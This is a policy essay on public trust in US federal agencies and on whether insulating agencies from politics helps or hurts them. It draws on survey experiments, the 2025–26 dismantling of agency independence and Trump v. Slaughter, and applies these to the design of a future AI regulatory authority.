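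The reasons people give for distrusting the agencies mostly concern political interference. In the Harvard poll, 68 percent agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced the federal health agencies' recommendations too much, and 60 percent that the agencies had made too many decisions without following standard processes. Among people who had heard about the new vaccine schedule, 53 percent told KFF that it lowered their trust in the agencies, while 14 percent said it raised it. About half of the Republicans in this group said it made no difference. People aren't always good judges of what changed their minds, and partisans may just be repeating a complaint they have heard. Still, few people in either party seem to think these agencies are too independent. Only 41 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans were confident that the agencies act without interference from outside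 interests.

State and local health departments offer a rough comparison with the CDC, because Kennedy doesn't run them. In the Harvard poll, trust fell by 14 points for state departments, 12 for local ones and 27 for the CDC. If the smaller falls reflect a general loss of trust in public health, about half of the CDC's fall was specific to the agency. That share was larger if distrust of the CDC spread to the state and local departments.

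Politicians who run an agency can also damage its standing among their own voters. Trump officials criticised the Federal Emergency Management Agency and signalled that they would pass more of its work to the states. The agency's positive ratings fell by 37 points among Democrats and 6 among Republicans (Government Executive, 2025). By October 2026, Republican support for Cabinet departments was declining too (Chalfant, *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds*, 2026).

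### One crisis or several?

*Capturing the Public* (White and Neblo, 2021) argues that most agencies have not faced a legitimacy crisis, although most writers on the subject assume that the whole administrative state has lost legitimacy. It defines a crisis as resistance so widespread or intense that it seriously threatens to make a policy fail. By that definition, the CDC was in crisis during the pandemic, when protests and refusals to follow its advice helped the virus spread. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was also in crisis during Trump's first term, when protesters tried to obstruct its agents.

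White and Neblo supported this with polls in which even the least popular agencies did better than elected politicians. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 65 percent approval and ICE 46 percent, against 39 percent for the presidency and 13 percent for Congress. But the agency figures came from Pew's question about favourable opinions, and the others apparently from Gallup's question about confidence in institutions, which counts only people with a good deal of confidence. The comparison therefore overstates the agencies' advantage.

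The figures for 2026 are mixed. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,062 adults in which eight of twelve agencies had more favourable than unfavourable ratings. The National Park Service had a 73 percent favourable rating and the IRS 37 percent. In the same survey, 30 percent approved of Trump's performance (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, 2026). Gallup's job ratings, a harder test, are worse for the agencies. The CDC and the FDA scored below the Supreme Court, whose approval had fallen to a record low of 33 percent, according to Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*. The Postal Service scored 58 percent.

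There is more evidence of a general decline now than in 2021. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows in trust in the federal government's handling of domestic and international problems, and in each of its three branches. But White and Neblo's test concerns resistance, and low trust doesn't always lead to it. Trust in the CDC's recommendations had fallen to 50 percent, but 77 percent of Americans in the Harvard poll still wanted schools to require childhood vaccination, including 65 percent of Republicans. On balance, White and Neblo's argument still holds, although distrust has spread well beyond the agencies they named.

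White and Neblo also think that insulation can reduce hostility, though the backlash argument assumes the opposite. In their account, when control of an agency goes to whoever wins the presidency, each side prepares to seize it or to resist the other's control, good-faith discussion breaks down, and opponents come to see each other as enemies. They would therefore give more agencies bipartisan boards whose members a president can remove only for cause.

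What an agency does seems to matter more for its public standing than how closely the president controls it. Pew's 2025 survey gives some support to the idea that more independent agencies divide the parties less. Favourable opinions of the Federal Reserve differed by 19 points between the parties, compared with 29 for the CDC and 59 for ICE, both of which the president controls. In 2026 the Fed ranked fourth in popularity among the twelve agencies, behind the park, weather and postal services, though 22 percent of people had no opinion of it. But the president also controls the park and weather services, where the gaps between the parties were only one and six points.

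## Does insulating an agency from politics raise or lower trust in it?

In Feinstein's experiments, insulating an agency from politics made people slightly more willing to call its decision legitimate, for all three of the American agencies he studied. The backlash argument implies instead that people should trust an agency less when they learn that politicians can't control it. Experiments test this better than polls do, because agencies such as the Federal Reserve and ICE differ in far more than who can dismiss their leaders.

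### An experiment on three agencies

Feinstein, who teaches at the Wharton School, analysed answers from 9,078 people recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Half had voted for Trump in 2020 and half for Biden. Each person read a short account in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) banned most loans with annual interest above 36 percent, the Department of Transportation (DOT) limited truckers to ten hours' work a day, or the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let power plants release 10 percent more pollution to lower energy prices. The accounts also varied in whether Trump or Biden was president. Participants then rated their agreement that the decision was legitimate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Feinstein did not define "legitimate" because he wanted to measure legitimacy as ordinary people understand it.

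The accounts differed mainly in how the agency reached its decision. In the version about insulated experts, the agency had to hire staff based on their training, political leaders were not allowed to fire them for disagreeing, and these staff wrote the policy and a technical report explaining it. In the version about public participation, the agency invited comments, spent months considering them and answered them in a report. In the version about presidential control, the president picked an agency head who shared his views and whom he could fire at any time. He then called for the policy in a speech, and his aides approved it. Two neutral versions left all of this out. The longer one added routine details about how agencies issue rules, so that length alone could not explain a higher rating.

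| Decision | Short neutral text | Long neutral text | Insulated experts | Public participation | Presidential control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFPB bans high-interest loans | 5.31 | 5.44 | 5.66 | 5.59 | 5.17 |
| DOT limits truckers' hours | 5.52 | 5.57 | 5.76 | 5.68 | 5.53 |
| EPA allows more pollution | 3.39 | 3.42 | 3.65 | 3.56 | 3.59 |

Ratings were highest for insulated experts in every row, at 0.19 to 0.23 points above those for the long neutral text. The gain was statistically significant for all three agencies, though only just for the EPA, where the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a point. These effects are small, about an eighth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread). Ignoring ties, a random reader of the expert version would give a higher rating than a random reader of the neutral one only about 54% of the time.

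Public participation also raised the average rating for each agency by 0.11 to 0.15 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant on its own, and the result for the agencies combined was borderline. Feinstein acknowledges that reading that other people sent in comments is a weak substitute for taking part.

Presidential control had no consistent effect. It lowered the CFPB's rating by 0.27 points and barely changed the DOT's. The EPA's rating was higher under presidential control, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Feinstein writes at one point that none of the results for presidential control was significant, but by his own figures the CFPB's drop was statistically significant.

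These comparisons are weakened by their timing. Feinstein added the long neutral text in 2023, a year after he tested the other versions, so participants were not randomly assigned to read either it or the text about experts. The short neutral text avoids this problem because it was tested in 2022. Compared with that text, the gain from insulated experts is larger, at 0.24 to 0.35 points, though part of it could come from the expert text's extra length. The CFPB's fall under presidential control shrinks by about half. The finding about experts therefore looks more secure than the one about presidents.

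### What party loyalty changed

Some groups of voters responded to presidential control very differently from the average. Trump voters who read that Trump had influenced a decision rated its legitimacy 0.55 points higher for the DOT and 0.63 points higher for the EPA. Those gains are nearly three times as large as the ones insulated experts produced among all participants for the same agencies. Trump voters rated the DOT's decision lower when Biden had influenced it, and Biden voters did the same for the CFPB's decision when Trump had. Feinstein found no clear effect in the other eight combinations of voter, president and agency, including every one in which Biden voters rated a decision Biden had influenced.

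By contrast, no group of voters found a decision less legitimate because insulated experts had made it. Even some of the president's supporters gave higher ratings when experts were in charge. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest form of premise 2, in which people resent an agency as soon as they learn it is insulated.

Participants also rated how much they supported each policy. In the three main versions, their legitimacy ratings were on average 0.35 points higher than their support ratings, so some people accepted decisions they disliked. Reading about experts raised legitimacy ratings but had no detectable effect on support. An AI authority that emphasised its independence could therefore hope for slightly more acceptance of an unpopular decision, but it would still have to defend the decision itself.

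The decision seems to matter much more than the procedure. The EPA's rating was about two points below the other agencies' ratings whoever was in charge, and that gap was roughly nine times the gain from having experts in charge. Feinstein suggests that people disliked the policy, since 80 percent of Americans in a 2020 poll wanted tougher limits on power plants' carbon emissions. He didn't vary the policy within an agency, so some of the gap could come from views of the EPA itself, but both parties' voters gave it low ratings.

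### How far do these results carry?

The expert version described trained staff, their job protection and their written reasons together, but an AI authority might have one without the others. The higher ratings could come entirely from respect for training rather than from insulation, and Feinstein says his design can't separate them. The version also protected only the staff, so the study didn't test for-cause protection for the head of an agency, which is what most disputes about independence concern.

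Feinstein thinks he may have underestimated the value of expertise, because participants probably assumed that experts were involved in every version. In a separate check, the expert version raised people's belief that the agency had used its expertise by only 0.3 points, while the participation and presidential versions moved the corresponding beliefs by more than three points. His inference about expertise is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether people also assumed that the experts were safe from dismissal.

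The participants were younger, richer and better educated than Americans in general, and 62 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. The sample included equal numbers of Trump and Biden voters, which balanced it by party but not by education. If people without degrees are more suspicious of experts, the gain would be smaller in the whole population.

The decisions were also fairly obscure. The CFPB and the DOT rarely make headlines, and none of the three policies divides people as abortion does. Feinstein cites a study of Congress in which fair procedures did less to make a decision legitimate when the issue was highly charged. In European experiments on local school decisions, people cared more about getting the outcome they preferred than about having a fair process. A decision to halt a popular AI system could resemble those cases more than it resembles a rule on truckers' hours.

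Perhaps the most important omission is a politician hostile to the agency. Each account included critics of the policy, but nobody attacked the agency or its right to decide. Participants read a neutral description of the agency's insulation, whereas many voters would first hear of an AI authority's independence from someone campaigning against it.

### When a president attacks the Federal Reserve

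Binder (2021), in *Presidential antagonism and central bank credibility*, tested how people respond to a real attack on an agency. In an online experiment, some participants saw a tweet by President Trump criticising the Fed, and others saw the tweet with a *Washington Post* article about the threat he posed to the Fed's independence. The tweet and article together polarised people, with more of them expressing high confidence in either the Fed or the president. An attack may therefore win an agency some supporters as well as opponents. But because the polarisation appeared when the article was added, we can't tell how much of it came from Trump's criticism and how much from the newspaper presenting it as a fight over independence.

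The attack also made the Fed's promise of low inflation less believable. Participants who saw the tweet, with or without the article, gave long-run inflation forecasts further from the Fed's target, even after Binder told them what the target was. An AI authority would similarly depend on public belief if it needed people to take its safety warnings seriously.

Legal independence has not stopped the public from associating the Fed with party politics, and people who think a president already controls an agency have little reason to trust it for being independent. Binder, Couture and Smit (2024) found in *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* that trust in the Fed is highest among members of the president's party, and that party makes more difference than other demographic characteristics. Independents have usually trusted it least, but in recent years members of the opposition party have.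 Researchers who surveyed 5,025 consumers projected that 84 percent would see the Fed as aligned with the Republicans during Trump's second term, according to the trade publication CFO Dive.

Explaining an agency's insulation from politics may help. *Central Bank Communication with the Polarized Public* (Kuang, Weber and Xie, 2025) reports a large survey experiment run on the day of Trump's second inauguration. People who saw the Fed as out of line with their own politics thought it less independent and trusted it less, but information about its structure and goals reduced this bias. In Germany, *Central Bank Communication as Public Opinion?* (Baerg, Duell and Lowe, 2025) found that central-bank information had the strongest effect on the inflation expectations of people who already supported the European Central Bank. The German study didn't measure trust, so the two results don't conflict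 directly, but they suggest that an agency's explanations may have the least effect on the people it most needs to persuade.

### Independent compared with what?

Many people seem not to know who would gain power if an agency lost its independence. DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025), in *Information, Party Politics, and Public Support for Central Bank Independence*, tested what happens when people find out. In August 2024 the researchers surveyed about 1,500 Americans, also through Prolific. After reading how the Fed works, about half of the respondents wanted its independence left as it was, about 30 percent wanted less and under 20 percent wanted more. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

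The researchers then told most participants that a less independent Fed would probably mean a more powerful president, who might overturn its policies, remove its officials or even set interest rates. When they asked the question again, support for independence was 24 percent of a standard deviation higher than among people who had not read this. The estimated effect was 41 percent of a standard deviation among those who remembered the information later in the survey. Some of the 30 percent who wanted a weaker Fed had apparently not considered who would gain the power it lost.

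Because Kamala Harris had just entered the presidential race, DiGiuseppe and colleagues could also tell some people that Trump was likely to win and others that Harris was. Among people who identified with a party, support for independence rose by 0.44 standard deviations if they read that the other party was ahead, but by only 0.15 if they read that their own was. This difference came mostly from Democrats, perhaps because Republicans' expectations of a Trump victory were harder to change. When the researchers went back to some of the same people after the election, Democrats had become more supportive of the Fed's independence and Republicans less supportive.

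These results help explain why abstract questions about independence are hard to interpret. The researchers framed the choice as one between the Fed and a president. An opponent of an AI authority would frame it differently, perhaps as one between unelected officials and the people, or between officials and a product's users. The authority's popularity could depend on which comparison voters have in mind.

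### Why people accept experts, and when they stop

Feinstein offers several reasons why insulation might be popular. People may recognise that they don't know enough to decide, even on how to balance competing values. They may also accept limits on their own side in exchange for limits on the other, preferring a moderate civil service to policy that swings after each election. This resembles the "intertemporal insurance" in Gratton and Edenhofer's model. Finally, people may want experts to decide as long as the public keeps some way to object.

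Earlier research by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse supports the last of these. Their book *Stealth Democracy* (2002), based on a national survey and focus groups, found, in Feinstein's summary, that most Americans have little interest in policy, avoid politics and like the idea of experts making the decisions. But they also want to be able to step in on rare occasions, especially when they suspect that decision-makers are serving themselves. People will give up some democratic accountability to get rulers who aren't self-interested.

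If that is right, support for experts depends on people believing that the experts have good motives. A politician could then turn people against an agency by convincing them that its experts are looking after themselves or their friends, without having to persuade them that experts should never make decisions. An AI authority that recruited heavily from AI companies would be open to that accusation, however well its staff behaved.

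Whether insulation raises trust also depends on the subject. DiGiuseppe and colleagues cite work by Eri Bertsou, Daniele Caramani and others which finds that citizens, particularly in democracies, seem to prefer experts to politicians on technical questions. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is a technical question, but the preference may not extend to deciding how many jobs a society should let AI replace, which mostly isn't one. And people who want experts mainly because they distrust politicians might prefer an insulated authority to a ministry without trusting either much.

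### What kind of AI regulator do people prefer?

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people about AI in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They used a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, to estimate how much each feature matters. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, had either governments or technology firms write the rules, and applied either nationally or internationally. Every participant judged nine pairs, covering AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

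Support for regulation was strong everywhere. It averaged 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted support. People's clearest preference was for safety over innovation. They chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent.

They cared much less about who wrote the rules. They preferred government to technology firms by only about three points, and international to national rules by about the same margin. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government, but Brazilians slightly preferred the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents across the seven countries as a whole had no clear preference. Americans didn't clearly favour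 either national or international rules, while the Chinese favoured national ones.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group cared less about safety and more about having government in charge. If people from that group design an AI authority, they could easily overestimate how much the public values its institutional form and underestimate how much the public values protection from harm.

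The study doesn't test insulation, because a "government authority" could be a ministry that takes orders from the president or a commission that nobody can dismiss, and participants couldn't say which they preferred. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules matching public preferences are more likely to last, but they measured preferences only once and did not follow any regulator over time. The results show that an AI authority would start with public support for its purpose, at least if that purpose is safety. They give little reason to think that many people would fight for a particular way of organising it, since even the less popular features got average ratings above the middle of the scale.

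### How can voters like independence and back a leader who ends it?

When voters choose between candidates, an agency's independence is usually a small part of the decision. Suppose 60 percent of a leader's supporters want an agency to stay independent, but only one in twenty of them would change their vote over it. The leader would then lose 3 percent of his supporters by ending its independence. He could make up the loss by winning other voters, for instance with lower interest rates before an election. A poll would still show that most of his supporters disagreed with him about the agency.

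Party loyalty further reduces the political risk of interfering with an agency. In a 2020 study by Graham and Svolik, cited by DiGiuseppe and colleagues, committed partisans stuck with their party's candidates even when those candidates compromised on fair elections or checks on power. Voters who forgive that will probably also forgive the dismissal of a regulator. Some may come to approve of it, as the Trump voters in Feinstein's experiment did when Trump influenced a decision.

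Leaders also rarely ask voters explicitly to choose between independence and political control. According to DiGiuseppe and colleagues, Trump repeatedly criticised the Fed's leadership during the 2024 campaign and some Democrats in Congress demanded lower interest rates, but neither told voters who would set rates if the Fed lost its independence. A voter could agree that rates were too high without having considered whether a president should set them.

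The pressure to end independence may therefore come more from leaders than from voters. In democracies from 1991 to 2020, central banks faced more attacks where the ruling party was built around its leader, according to research described by Michigan State University. Such leaders were more likely to press for looser monetary policy and to reduce the bank's independence. The comparison can't rule out that voters who choose such leaders also dislike central banks, but the American surveys show little sign that the public wants the president to set interest rates.

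Public opinion may still matter after an agency loses its first protections. Feinstein describes a possible feedback loop in which politicians weaken the civil service in the name of democracy, people then see the agencies as less legitimate, and that makes further cuts easier. The fall in Democrats' trust in the CDC after 2025 is consistent with the loss of legitimacy he describes. But the effects he measured are small, so something else would probably have to drive the loop, such as a visible failure by the weakened agency.

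## How did the United States remove the independence of its agencies in 2025 and 2026?

Within two months of Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025, his administration had challenged every protection of American agencies' independence. It dismissed commissioners who had for-cause protection, put independent agencies' rules under White House review, froze money that Congress had approved and began mass layoffs. The Supreme Court let much of this go ahead. In June 2026 it ruled that Congress could not protect the leaders of most independent agencies from dismissal.

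### How each barrier fell

The dismissals began in January 2025, when Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the National Labor Relations Board. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that he then dismissed dozens of officials protected by statute, and that members of at least eight agencies sued. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), he also fired Democrats at agencies that protect people from workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

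Lower courts at first reinstated some of these officials, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had let Congress protect commissioners from being fired at will. But from May 2025 the Supreme Court suspended such reinstatements while the lawsuits continued. In practice, the protection stopped working more than a year before the Court formally overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

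A February 2025 executive order then extended the White House budget office's review of important rules to independent agencies. It exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates, but not its regulation of banks. The new power to dismiss commissioners also made the review effective, because those who ignored the order could expect to lose their jobs.

The administration also withheld money. It froze foreign aid on Trump's first day. A week later it tried to pause most federal grants and loans, but it withdrew that instruction within two days. A 1974 law limits a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the financial year that the money would expire before Congress had to answer. The Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion of it.

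The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that Elon Musk led in practice until May 2025, pushed agencies to cancel contracts and cut staff, sometimes using AI tools. About 317,000 people left the federal civilian workforce in 2025 and 68,000 joined, shrinking it by roughly a tenth. Most of those who left resigned or retired, many after an offer of several months' pay.

### Three agencies, three outcomes

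The Department of Education, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, were early targets but fared differently.

| | Staff before | Staff after | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | More than 10,000 | Almost none by September 2025 | 83% of programmes cancelled | State Department took over the rest in July 2025 |
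| CFPB | About 1,700 | About 1,030 in July 2026 | Limit on yearly funding cut by 46% | Open, with little enforcement |
| Department of Education | 4,133 | About 2,180 after the March 2025 layoffs | About $79 billion for 2026, little changed | Open, with some programmes moving to other departments |

The Trump administration closed USAID, which managed more than $35 billion a year, in about five months without a vote in Congress to abolish it. Trump also ordered the education secretary to prepare to close her department as far as the law allowed, and in July 2025 the Supreme Court let the layoffs there proceed. But Congress kept funding the department, which by law only Congress can abolish.

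The dispute over the CFPB was still in court in late 2026. Trump fired the bureau's director in February 2025 and made Russell Vought, his budget director, acting director. In *Testimony of the Honorable Russell T. Vought* (2026), Vought told senators that the agency he took over was "weaponized" and had gone far beyond its legal powers. Courts blocked his first plan, to lay off 90 percent of the staff. Senators wrote in a letter published by Sen. Warner's office (2026) that Vought had admitted in October 2025 that he wanted to close the bureau within months, while government lawyers were telling a court that no such plan existed.

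In March 2026 the CFPB proposed keeping 556 people, which its deputy director argued was enough to meet its legal duties (Gradler, *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*, 2026). An appeals court stopped the bureau from making the cuts immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). The bureau and its union then agreed to pause the layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). Vought's term as acting director ran out in August, and Mark Paoletta, another budget office official, replaced him. At that point a Senate committee had not yet voted on Trump's nominee for the permanent post (Texas Bankers Association, *Paoletta is new CFPB acting director*, 2026).

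Even without the layoffs, the bureau does much less than it used to. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It has started one case since adopting its new priorities, whereas it used to start 8 to 56 a year. The bureau told the auditors that the changes reduce the burden on business and respect the limits of its authority.

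The CFPB's funding from the Federal Reserve protects it from a hostile Congress, but not from a director who doesn't want the money. In November 2025, according to the trade publication Banking Dive, government lawyers told a court that the bureau's funds would run out early in 2026. They argued that the bureau could draw only on the Fed's profits, and that the Fed had none. A judge rejected this argument in December, and the bureau asked for more money in January. Congress had already lowered the limit on how much the bureau could request.

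None of the three was a classic independent agency when Trump took office. He could dismiss the heads of USAID and the Education Department at will, and a 2020 Supreme Court ruling had removed the CFPB director's protection against being fired without cause.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court's ruling on commissioners, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws against unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Five commissioners lead it for staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party. Under the statute, a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018. He told her that keeping her on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities,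 and didn't accuse her of any of the failings listed in the statute.

The Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, who needs subordinates to exercise it and can be held responsible for their actions only if he can remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The Court considers all of this executive work, so it concluded that the commissioners act for the president and he may dismiss them at will. It overruled its 1935 decision, which had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC as partly legislative and partly judicial.

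This reasoning follows unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president and that Congress may not give any of it to officials he doesn't control. The theory had little support on the Court in 1988, when the justices voted seven to one to uphold job protection for a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. When Samuel Alito appeared before the Senate in 2006, his opponents cited his belief in broad presidential power as a main reason to reject him, according to *A President Unbound*, a critical essay published by the *California Law Review*.

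Roberts also argued on democratic grounds that people know whom to thank, whom to blame and "whom to fire" when one person is in charge, but that officials can point to one another when power is spread among commissions. He added that agencies insulated from the president are still exposed to politics, because Congress gains influence over them instead. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent, to support this point.

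Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that accountability matters but argued that the Constitution also values stability and impartiality. Presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. She also noted that the other safeguards depend on job protection. A rule that reserves seats for both parties does little if the president can fire everyone from the other party, and the FTC had only two commissioners left. In her view, the choice between independence and control belonged to Congress and the president, who had together created such agencies for well over a century.

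Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shared some of the dissenters' concern. Congress had given these agencies power to make rules and judge cases on the assumption that they would be independent, and now the president controls that power too. Congress needed only a simple majority to give the power away, but the president can veto any bill to take it back, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch therefore wants the courts to limit what Congress can delegate.

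The Court left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, or officials whose work isn't executive. It also did not address lower-ranking officials or the civil service, although the dissenters thought its reasoning could apply to both. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still restrain agencies by requiring, for example, a minimum number of members or votes from both parties before an agency acts. Such rules can't make a president's appointees enforce the law, because they only block action.

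On the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep the Federal Reserve's protection. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority treated the Fed as the successor to two early national banks that presidents did not fully control. The Court also held that a president must tell a governor the charges and let her respond, and that courts may review his reasons. Cook kept her seat while her case continued, but the Court did not decide whether the allegations would justify removing her. Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

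### Does an election settle how every agency should act?

Suppose a candidate promises to break up monopolies and wins. Under the old rules, appointees of the president she defeated could still hold a majority on the FTC, with years left to serve, and keep the existing policy in place. When Trump took office, three of the five commissioners were Democrats, and he had a seat to fill only because the outgoing chair followed custom and resigned.

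A president also answers to the whole country, while each member of Congress who pressures independent agencies answers to only one state or district. Banking Dive reports that Vought made a related complaint about the CFPB, that it never had to justify itself to Congress because it was exempt from annual funding votes. He considered that exemption a worse defect than the bureau's single unelected director.

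Presidential control is also easier to reverse than insulation, since the next president can dismiss this one's appointees. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, an article for the conservative *Daily Signal*, Smith (2026) stresses that the ruling gives this power to any president. Trump also promised in a 2023 campaign video to bring independent agencies such as the FTC back under presidential authority, and he won the next election. Republicans told *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) that the ruling would make government more accountable to voters.

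The main difficulty is that voters choose a president for many reasons at once. Suppose one candidate would close three agencies and the other would keep them all. Five people each vote for the candidate they agree with on at least two of the three.

| | Agency 1 | Agency 2 | Agency 3 | Votes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Close | Close | Keep | Close all |
| Voter 2 | Close | Keep | Close | Close all |
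| Voter 3 | Keep | Close | Close | Close all |
| Voter 4 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep all |
| Voter 5 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep all |

The candidate who would close every agency wins by three votes to two, although each agency has the support of three of the five voters. Real voters also care about prices, immigration and other issues, and few choose a president because of the FTC. A second-term president can't run again, so voters can punish only his party.

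This problem applies to congressional elections too, and commissioners don't face elections at all, so it doesn't show that independent agencies represent voters better. But it means that winning the presidency is weak evidence that voters wanted any particular agency cut. Presidential control may also now make policy swing more sharply each time the presidency changes hands, a practical drawback that the law firm Gibson Dunn raises in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026).

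### Did public hostility drive the changes?

Many Americans liked the idea of DOGE more than what it did. In an NBC News poll in March 2025, 46 percent called it a good idea and 40 percent a bad one. But in a Quinnipiac University poll of voters that month, 54 percent said Musk and DOGE were hurting the country and 40 percent said they were helping. Sixty percent disapproved of how Musk and DOGE treated federal workers.

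Public support for the affected agencies varied. In the Quinnipiac poll, 60 percent opposed closing the Education Department and 33 percent supported it. Foreign aid had less support. KFF found in early 2025 that 58 percent of Americans thought the country spent too much on it, but that share fell to 34 percent once people heard that aid was about 1 percent of the federal budget. People in Feinstein's experiment mostly accepted the CFPB's limit on interest rates as legitimate.

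These national figures could understate the role of public hostility, because a president can act with the support of his own voters alone, and most Republicans supported DOGE. A widespread belief that government wastes money probably made the cuts easier to defend. But some of the country's most popular agencies, including the National Weather Service and the National Park Service, lost staff too.

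Prepared plans explain the choice of targets better. Project 2025 was a programme for the next Republican president, organised by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research centre. In 2023 it proposed overruling *Humphrey's Executor* and abolishing the Education Department and the CFPB. Vought wrote one of its chapters. The public didn't demand this programme. In a September 2024 NBC News poll, 4 percent of voters viewed Project 2025 positively and 57 percent negatively, and Trump disowned it during the campaign. The plan doesn't explain the closure of USAID, which it proposed only to shrink.

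The legal campaign began even earlier and depended even less on public opinion. Conservative lawyers had developed its theory since the 1980s. The Court narrowed *Humphrey's Executor* in 2010 and 2020, in cases brought by an accounting firm and a law firm that objected to the bodies regulating them. Republican presidents appointed all six justices who adopted the theory in *Slaughter*.

The episode most strongly supports the fourth of the backlash argument's five premises, that an agency's protections fail under attack. For-cause protection had lasted ninety years, but it failed within months when a president defied it and the Court declined to enforce it. The Fed is the exception so far. There is little sign that insulation had made voters hostile (premise 2) or that attacking agencies was popular enough to win elections (premise 3), although Trump's promise to control them didn't prevent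 his victory.

The episode gives less support to the fifth premise, that insulation leaves an agency worse off in the end. The president did gain control of the FTC, an insulated agency. But USAID, which fared worst, had always been under political control, and so had the Education Department, which lost about half its staff. Three agencies are too few to settle the comparison, especially since the president chose which ones to attack. They do show that an agency without insulation can be just as easy to destroy, even when nobody resents its independence.

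## What happens when career staff lose their job protection?

The *Slaughter* ruling lets presidents replace agency leaders, but career staff do most of the testing, inspecting and drafting, and they usually stay when the leaders change. A new agency head can order a laboratory to stop studying a chemical, but she can't easily make its chemists report that the chemical is harmless if she can't fire them for refusing. An AI authority's leaders could therefore lose their job protection while its staff keep theirs, and staff protection is the kind that slightly raised legitimacy ratings in Feinstein's experiments.

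By mid-2026 the Trump administration had taken this protection away from about 8,000 people and had written rules that could reach many more.

### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

An agency can normally dismiss a career employee only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service". The employee can usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employment disputes, and then to the courts. But a 1978 law exempts jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character from these protections, and the dispute is about how many jobs that phrase covers.

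In October 2020 President Trump signed an order creating Schedule F, a category of federal jobs without the usual protections against firing, and told agencies to list the career staff who belonged in it. *The Return of Schedule F* (Bednar, 2025) describes how differently agencies read the order. The White House budget office listed 415 of its 610 employees, including administrative assistants and IT specialists, while the Treasury said none of its staff qualified. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021, before any agency had moved anyone into the category.

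The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, then tried to prevent a revival. Its April 2024 rule limited the exemption to political appointees and let career staff keep their protection if an agency moved them against their will. But a later administration could repeal the rule through the same rulemaking procedure. In January 2025 Trump declared the rule unenforceable and brought the category back as Schedule Policy/Career. OPM's final rule of February 2026 completed the repeal.

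Agencies propose which jobs to move and OPM reviews the proposals, but the president decides. Employees in the new category must "faithfully implement administration policies", and an agency may dismiss them for failing to, but they don't have to support the president personally. They lose the usual dismissal procedures and the right to appeal to the board. Kupor (2026) stresses in *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule* that agencies must still hire on merit and may not punish anyone for their party or for reporting wrongdoing.

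These bans are now harder to enforce. Whistleblowers used to be able to complain to the Office of Special Counsel, a separate agency that investigates reprisals. According to Defense One (2026), staff in the new category must instead ask the general counsel of the agency they are accusing to investigate.

### Which jobs have moved?

OPM originally estimated that Schedule Policy/Career would cover 50,000 jobs, about 2 percent of the federal workforce. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted just over 4,800 positions moved by Trump's order of June 3, 2026, some of them held by several people. OPM's director said that 97 percent were at or above the top grade of the main federal pay scale.

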